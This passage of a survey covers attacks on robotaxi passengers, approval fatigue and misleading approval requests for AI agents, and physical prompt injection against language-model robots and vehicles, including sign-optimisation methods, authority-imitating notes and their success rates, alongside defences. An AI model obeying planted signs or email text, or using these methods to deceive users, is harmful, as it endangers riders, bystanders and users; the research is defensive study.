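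In May 2026, according to Barmann, two vandals smashed the windscreen of a car while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, and he feared for his life.

Anders Sorman-Nilsson felt no less safe without a driver when five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open up. The locked doors and cameras reassured him, and he told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The men left after about five minutes.

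Waymo called the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence", and its cars made 15 million trips in 2025, so a serious attack on any one trip is unlikely. But there are too few cases in the press to estimate the rate reliably. In Denver, Waymo had recorded about four times as many incidents as it reported to the police.

### Driving away or staying put

A human taxi driver would probably have driven away from Fulop's attacker. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the robotaxi should have done the same, even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. Pushing past people endangers bystanders, but if the car always yields, anyone can trap its riders.

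Software that recognised attacks would help, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a fleet's cars stop for a nearby person ten million times a year, and 100 of those people are attackers. Software that recognised 90% of the attacks and mistook one harmless person in 10,000 for an attacker would free the riders in 90 cases. In about 1,000 others, the car would drive off close to someone who was crossing the road or waving to a friend. An attacker could also fake an assault on the car to make it push through a crowd.

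Making the cars less cautious around cones would be dangerous too, because a protester's cone looks the same as one protecting a road crew. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade entered a construction zone on a highway near San Francisco. He said it went through the cones and sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

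Without a driver, robotaxi riders lose some social protection. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* observes that people on the street could once think of any moving car as a person using a machine. A driver can argue with an attacker, call to passers-by or look ready to drive off. When a robotaxi stops predictably, the attacker can infer that none of this will happen.

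Staying put is the safer default while the doors and windows keep the attacker out. Once someone is breaking the glass, the rider is at much greater risk, and remote staff should be able to authorise the car to move slowly in a direction the cameras show is clear. This would not have freed a car surrounded by people, but it would not require the car to push anyone aside.

### Doors, remote staff and detours

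Locked doors gave Fulop time, but he believed a window would eventually have broken if the man had kept hitting the same one. Watson's attackers did break the windscreen. Locked doors are therefore useful mainly if help arrives before the glass breaks, and in Fulop's case the police came only after the car had left.

Waymo's software also prevents riders from taking the wheel, which protects the car from intruders. In Los Angeles in March 2024, a man got into an empty Waymo after it had dropped off a passenger and tried to put it into gear, but the controls didn't respond. A remote worker warned him over the car's communication system and then called the police, who arrested him, according to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). If riders could override the software, so could a thief in the driver's seat. A horn or alarm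 button for riders would be much less risky than an override.

Letting remote staff order a car to move despite a person nearby would also give attackers a reason to call the staff with false emergencies. Staff should base such a decision on the cameras and the rider's live connection, and the car should still refuse to drive into anyone.

A company can also send its other cars around a blocked street. This limits the traffic jam, but it doesn't help a car that is already trapped, and it lets a few people with cones close a street to robotaxis. It would hardly have helped in Denver, where the attacker was driving around too.

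### What cameras and the law can do

A robotaxi usually records whoever attacks it. In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism over three days in June, and the cars' cameras had captured every incident. He pleaded not guilty. The Independent reported that Waymo also sued two people that year, accusing them of attacking its cars.

But Waymo controls the recordings, and it refused to give Watson the video of the attack on his car. San Francisco police told him they could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo pressed charges, according to Barmann. An independent procedure for preserving and releasing such footage would protect riders whose interests differ from the company's.

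Cameras can also provoke attacks. Michigan Public (2026) describes protesters in Los Angeles who vandalised Waymos in 2025, apparently out of anger that police could use the cars' recordings. A company that keeps more video to protect its riders also reduces the privacy of bystanders, who never agreed to be filmed.

The law has mostly treated these attacks as property damage. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism, three of them for damage above $400 (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*). They alleged that he put a cone on one car's sensors and caved in another's windscreen with a passenger inside. None of the four counts was for an offence against the passenger.

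Denver police had pictures of the suspect and his car, but prosecutors at first did not consider the attacks a crime. A deputy district attorney called them a civil matter, and a spokesman said there had been no damage, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the district attorney's office later said it was collecting evidence of damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the attacks. On 3 December officials were still deciding whether the attacks were a crime, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

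Tangermann puts the cost of all the incidents together at about $2,000, or about $67 each over 30 incidents, while Cuthbertson puts it at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. According to Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, former federal prosecutor Jason Dunn argued that causing these costs probably amounts to criminal mischief, which in Colorado means knowingly damaging another's property.

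Damage is a poor test for a tactic that mainly stops the car. Colorado also has offences of obstructing a street and of knowingly confining a person without consent, neither of which requires damage. Obstruction seems to fit the cones better. Confinement would be hard to prove if, as Hunley thought, the man didn't know anyone was inside. It is unclear how a court would apply either offence to a driverless car, but an obstruction charge would at least address the blocking.

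### People who approve an agent's actions

A person supervising a software agent often sees a short description of its next action and a button to approve it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests. This rate is little evidence of whether users are careful enough to notice attacks, because if one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.99%.

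Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of approval fatigue. Its sample was large enough to give the overall refusal rate a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which suggests that repeated requests wear people down, though the testers who continued longest may have differed from the rest.

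These two rates allow a rough comparison between asking about every step and asking only about consequential ones, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. Suppose the agent takes a hundred steps and the dangerous one comes late. If it asks about every step, the user refuses the dangerous one about 5% of the time. If it asks rarely, the user may still be as alert as at the start of a session. Let *c* be the share of dangerous steps that the software recognises as consequential. The user then stops a share of

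*c* × 17%

Asking rarely is better whenever *c* is above 5/17, or about 29%. Software that missed two-thirds of the dangerous steps would still do slightly better than asking about everything. But even if it missed none, the user would still approve 83% of them, so asking less often can't replace the technical limits in the previous section. An attacker can also divide a harmful action into steps that look minor, so the software must consider their combined effect.

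Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every request, but these figures don't show whether they would notice an attack.

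### Misleading approval requests

Alertness doesn't help if the request for approval is misleading. In the false-data attacks by Choi and colleagues, described in the previous section, programming agents asked for approval but explained their actions using the attacker's made-up record. A user who read the explanation carefully would have had more reason to approve.

An attacker can also hide the dangerous part of an approval request. In September 2025 the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in a GitHub issue could make Claude Code produce a request so long that the dangerous command scrolled out of view, leaving only harmless-looking text above the approval question.

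Ordinary software should therefore build the request from the tool call. For a payment, it can show the recipient's account, the amount and whether the user has paid that account before. It can place the agent's explanation below these facts and label it as the agent's own. The exact text of a command is accurate, but someone who can't read it needs a plain statement of what the command would do, such as "This would send three files to a new address."

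### Agents that deceive their own users

An attacker may want the user, not the agent, to take the harmful step. The Decoder notes that such attacks can use technical-sounding summaries and rely on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output.

In a July 2025 demonstration, researchers at 0din, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI products, put invisible text at the end of an email. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini for a summary, Gemini added a warning that their password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. The email contained no link or attachment for a filter to catch, and the warning seemed to come from Google. Google said it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

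The "summarise with AI" buttons described earlier, which plant favourable memories in assistants, are a commercial version of this. Microsoft counted more than 50 planted prompts from 31 companies. If the assistant later recommends one of these companies, the user has little reason to connect the advice with a button they clicked weeks earlier.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a compromised agent deceives them. They tested 303 participants on a realistic research platform with nine scenarios, including some from healthcare, software development and human resources. They identified six ways users' judgement failed, and found that participants who were aware of a risk often didn't act to protect themselves. This suggests that a general warning that AI can make mistakes will do little to protect users.

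Showing sources gives users something specific to check. If Gemini's summary had placed the relevant passage of the email beside each statement, the password warning would have had no visible passage to support it. A recommendation could similarly come with the website and date of the saved memory it relies on. But sources only help people who check them, and they don't expose a lie written openly in the source itself, such as false account details on a bill.

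For payments and other serious actions, the user should confirm through a channel that the agent can't read or alter. European banking rules offer a model. For most online payments, the bank must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the approval code works only for that combination. If the user approves a $200 payment to a plumber, a compromised agent can't use the code to send $2,000 to someone else. The code must also go to a device that the agent can't read. In the Comet demonstration described earlier, the browser agent took a login code from the user's Gmail.

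It is often unclear who should pay when these measures fail. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's researchers see an "accountability gap" between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. A user who clicked "approve" may get the blame, even if an attacker controlled the wording of the request. Making companies bear part of the loss would give them a reason to write clearer approval requests.

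### When to involve a person

A person adds protection when they know something the attacker can't change and have time to use it. If a bill from the plumber contains a new account number, the user can call the plumber on the phone number they used last year. A remote worker at a robotaxi company can see through the cameras that someone is breaking a window, where the planning software may register only a person nearby. In the Fulop and Watson cases, the company's staff lacked a safe way to act on what they knew.

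A person is the easier target when everything they know about an action comes from the deceived system, or when they get so many requests that they stop reading them. Adding a second person doesn't help if both see the same false summary. For a large payment, a company would be better protected if one employee checked the account number with the supplier than if three employees approved the payment on the same screen.

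## From 2024: robots and vehicles that follow written and spoken language

A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language may also follow instructions that a stranger prints on paper and places in front of its camera. This weakness appeared when researchers began using language models as planners for robots, drones and cars.

### A language model as planner

Engineers cannot prepare a robot for every room or road. Language models contain a lot of general knowledge, so in 2022 researchers began asking them what a robot should do next. SayCan, a Google system, combined a model's suggestions with a list of skills its robot could carry out. Later systems used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and usually output text. DriveLM, a research system for cars, asks such a model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action.

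Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a banana in the blue basket. The software sends the model this request and a camera image, and the model returns a short plan. Ordinary control software then turns each step into movements of the arm. In symbols,

*y* = *f*(*p*, *I*)

where *p* is the text, *I* the image and *y* the plan. An attacker who can't touch *p* can still change part of *I* by putting a sign in the scene. The model combines text and image before it answers, so words on the sign can affect the plan much as words in the request do. This is physical prompt injection, and it works for the same reason as hidden text in an email: the model has no reliable way to separate information from orders.

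Robots and vehicles that follow written language can be attacked with a sign that the model reads correctly but should not obey. Better recognition can therefore make the attack easier, whereas an adversarial sticker works by making a model misread a stop sign.

### Talking a robot into harm

The first demonstrations, in 2024, attacked robots through the requests given to them rather than through signs in their surroundings. Robey and others built RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model controlling a robot accepts it and answers in a form that the robot's controller can execute. It worked on simulated and real robots, including the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that anyone could buy. Another group's BadRobot used role-play and misleading context to make language-controlled robots behave unsafely.

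In both cases the attacker gave the robot instructions as its user would. A company can restrict who gives instructions, but it has much less control over what appears in front of the robot's camera.

### Choosing a sign that works

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, found that simply holding up a sign often fails. In one street scene, DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to proceed and stopped for pedestrians. When the group changed only the sign's colours, DriveLM drove on. The group therefore searched for words and colours together, looking for the sign π that works on as many of *n* images as possible:

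maximise over π: number of images *i* for which *f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, π)) = *yᵢ*\*

Here *g* adds the sign to the image, and *yᵢ*\* is the answer the attacker wants.

A language model proposed short phrases, was told which ones had worked, and proposed more until it had about ten. A second program then tested combinations of phrase and colours. It picked a random sample, with all combinations equally likely at first, then made those similar to the best ones more likely to be picked next, and repeated the process. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's parameters, but must be able to query the same model beforehand and know the instructions its developer gave it.

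Wording mattered more than colour, though both helped. When a drone had to choose a landing site, phrases from the list in plain colours fooled GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases. A poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours fooled it in 6.3%, and the full method in 72.8%. An older kind of attack, a patch of meaningless pixels covering 5.5% of the image, fooled a different model in only 10% of landing tests. Enlarging the patch to 64% of the image raised this to 40%.

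### Four test settings

In the landing test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In the driving test, the sign was meant to make DriveLM choose a dangerous action, such as moving off while people were crossing. The tracking test used CloudTrack, which searches for a described object from the air. The attacker wrote the name of a police department on a civilian car so that the drone would mistake it for the patrol car it was looking for.

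For these three tests, Burbano and colleagues added the signs to the images digitally. The driving images were real street photographs, and the others came from simulators. For the fourth test, they printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked the small vehicle's way, so the right answer was to stop.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The images in the first three rows were not used to choose the signs.

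| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, gave the wrong driving answer in a third of cases even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better.

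In the landing test against GPT-4o, the signs worked in 72.8% of cases on the images used in the search and 71.4% on new images. A sign tailored to a single landing image worked in 84.4% of cases on that image but only 48.4% on new ones, so an attacker who doesn't know exactly where the drone will be does better with a sign that works from many positions. Simulated rain made little difference to the landing attack on GPT-4o. Signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English could also work, and English-speaking bystanders might not realise what they were for.

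The results for the real vehicle come from photographs, so they measure the model's decisions rather than collisions, but the photographs include uneven light, changing positions and camera distortion. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with a sign.

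In the vehicle test, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. The police label contained no order, so a filter that detects only commands would miss it.

### Distance, angle and an unknown request

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed signs to attack robots without knowing what the user had asked the robot to do. They tested six models on a camera-equipped ground vehicle that sent its images to a server for navigation decisions. The attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

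The attack weakened when the text became hard to read. With GPT-4o it worked in 93% of tests at one metre, 70% at four metres and 36% at five. The sign worked in 93% of tests when seen from straight ahead, but in only 12% at an angle of 60 degrees. Darkness made little difference, and the attack worked in 95% of tests at night. A larger sign would extend the range, and a vehicle driving towards a sign gives the attacker more chances as the letters appear larger.

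These percentages probably overstate the control an attacker gains. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer. An answer that mentioned the word while rejecting the instruction would count, and a vehicle may sometimes have a good reason to output "stop" even without the attack.

### Notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, studied a sorting task in which fruit belonged in a blue basket and vegetables in a green one. They placed printed notes in a real workspace and photographed it from above. Three models received the photographs and returned plans, but no robot carried them out. They tried 20 notes with three layouts and three wordings of the user's command, repeating each combination ten times. The control, a harmless note wishing the reader a nice day,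 never produced an attacker's outcome.

The 20 attack notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Unlike Burbano and colleagues, the group had not optimised the wording or colours, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

The most effective notes imitated messages from an operator, a control system or a safety authority. With GPT-4o and Gemini, these succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the user's command. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. When the user gave a fuller command that stated the complete sorting rule, Gemini's overall failure rate rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, partly because notes that rewrote the rule began to work.

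In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. GPT-4o's explanation, for example, was that it could not use the blue basket because a notice had declared it disabled. The robot had no way to check who had written the notice, which a human worker might well have believed too.

Qwen usually resisted without mentioning the note, so Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that it largely overlooked text in the scene and that a more conspicuous sign might succeed.

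### Text given directly to the planner

Some experiments bypass the camera and put the attacker's words directly into the planner's input. Their results are an upper bound on how well the attack would work, since a real robot might overlook or misread a sign. But they let researchers follow an attack through many steps, or from one robot to another.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a kitchen in which up to three robots had to put food in the fridge, with GPT-4o-mini planning for all of them. A false notice described a mug and an egg as contaminated and included a request to break both.

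In the runs with two robots, a single request to the model contained both robots' observations and asked for an action for each. When the notice appeared only among the first robot's observations, the second robot still took part in the breaking in all five runs. When the notice appeared only among the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to order, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the notice. This is doubtful, because a language model receives the whole request before it starts its answer. The results would also be consistent with the model tending to give extra jobs to robots listed later. Either way, the robot that misbehaves may not be the one that encountered the hostile text, which makes the cause harder to find.

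In 13 of 30 runs with two or three robots, the team completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Someone who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

Planning for each robot in a separate request stopped the attack from spreading to the second robot in a new set of five runs. That robot's involvement fell from 60% to zero, but the first robot still followed the notice, and the team completed somewhat less of the user's task. The researchers then tried 12 new wordings against this defence. One presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the second robot was carrying. It reached that robot through the team's shared memory, and in one of five runs the robot broke the egg after finishing its work. All these rates are rough because there were so few runs.

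False descriptions can be more effective than orders. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, changed the text that tells a planner where objects are, what they can be used for and which steps are complete. They tested recent models in three simulated environments, using only tasks that the robot completed without an attack. These are the averages:

| Model | Attacker's goal entered the plan | Attacker's goal was carried out |
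|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

Many hijacked plans failed because an object was out of reach, an action was unavailable or the plan was poor. This protection is accidental and varies between systems. In the kitchen simulation, the robots carried out nearly every hostile action they attempted.

Liu and colleagues also made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. They typed the false description themselves because the robot did not send camera images to its planner. The demonstration shows that false text can change a real robot's movement, but not that an attacker could introduce that text through a sign.

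### Ignoring or hiding text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against their 20 notes. The first added an instruction to ignore text in the scene. The second used a separate request to have the same model check the plan against the user's command and correct it if necessary. The third used text-recognition software to find and cover writing in the image. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

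| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the notes was tailored to the defence. This is an important gap because similar instructions in software agents looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. The second check also received the image, so an attacker could address part of a note to the checker. An attacker could try to get around covering with lettering that the recognition software misses but the model can read.

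The defences did not reduce performance on the sorting task, but that task required no reading. A robot that had all text hidden from it could not find a numbered shelf, tell two medicine bottles apart or notice a high-voltage warning. Telling the model to ignore only irrelevant text would preserve more of these abilities, but the model would then have to judge which text is relevant, and the most successful notes were written to look relevant.

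### Checking the plan against the physical state

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they conclude that a robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission and surroundings. Ordinary software can make part of that decision. If a sign directs a vehicle to proceed but a distance sensor detects an obstacle one metre ahead, the software can keep the vehicle stopped without interpreting the sign.

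RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and others published in 2025, applies this idea to whole plans. A separate language model, which never receives the user's request, turns general safety rules into specific ones using the robot's map of its surroundings. Another program then changes any plan that breaks them. Its designers report that under jailbreak attacks it cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to under 2.5%, including in tests with adaptive attackers. A false sign could instead put a wrong entry in the map, and the check would then approve a plan that is safe only according to the map.

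A plan check therefore needs at least some measurements that the sign cannot influence. Such measurements are easy to get for an obstacle's distance but hard to get for its meaning. For example, a lidar can confirm that a car is parked on the left, but not that it belongs to the police.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

A separate controller can restrict a robot's movements whatever its planner requests. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres, the controller might limit the approach speed *v*, in metres per second, to

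*v* ≤ *d* − 0.5

When the robot is 2.5 metres from a person, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres the robot may not come any closer. Engineers call this type of rule a control barrier function. If the person is also moving towards the robot, the controller needs a larger margin to allow for that movement and its own reaction time.

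Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people. It lists limits on force, pressure and energy based on what the human body can withstand. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 4-kilogram arm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed.

Such limits protect against physical prompt injection only if the planner cannot change them. Separate software, preferably on separate hardware, should enforce them, and no command should let a language model raise them. Feng and colleagues recommend safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot runs, together with hardware protection suited to the machine. The sign experiments by Burbano and colleagues and by Samarakoon and colleagues did not include a controller that enforces such limits, so they do not show how many dangerous plans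 it would stop.

The controller makes a robot work more slowly near people, and an attacker can exploit this by standing in the way, as people have already done to robotaxis carrying passengers. The controller also depends on its own sensors, which an attacker may deceive with the methods described earlier. It limits how a robot moves but not what task it carries out, so a robot could still put a knife in a microwave or medicine in the wrong box while moving at a safe speed.

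### Commands that prove who sent them

In a warehouse, the operator can send digitally signed commands, and the robot can refuse to treat any printed note as an "operator override". This defends against the notes that worked best in the sorting study, and it has little downside because real operators don't need to give such orders on paper.

Road workers, police officers and residents at the scene of an accident can all have legitimate reasons to direct a vehicle on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication fails there because nobody can list in advance everyone who has such a reason. A vehicle that ignored these people would also be dangerous.

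One compromise is to let unverified text make the robot more cautious, but never less cautious. A handwritten warning about a broken floor could make it slow down, stop or ask its operator. The robot would need confirmation from another source before following a sign that told it to speed up, enter a blocked area or choose a new target. In the sorting task, a note saying that the blue basket is disabled could interrupt the work but not send the fruit elsewhere. Attackers could still stop the robot with a sheet of paper, so this rule suits a cleaning robot better than a drone with little battery left. The rule is still a proposal, and these studies include no tests of it.

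### Commercial use

Some products already use such models, mostly alongside faster driving or control software. Ling and colleagues write that the need for quick responses keeps the models out of safety-critical control loops in cars, and that they mainly help to interpret scenes. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began adding a vision-language model to its cars in 2024 to provide recommendations to a faster driving network in unusual situations. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving software includes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare and complex scenes, and that a separate layer checks the paths the software generates.

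The sign experiments described here did not test either company's system. They mostly used general-purpose models without the other sensors, maps and checks that a commercial car has, so a 90% success rate against GPT-4o is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a robotaxi. The result is more relevant to a small company or hobbyist who connects a general-purpose model directly to a drone or a wheeled robot, which they can do without special equipment.

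There are no publicly documented attacks of this kind outside research. As with false road signs, an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary error by the machine, and many attackers could remove the sign afterwards.
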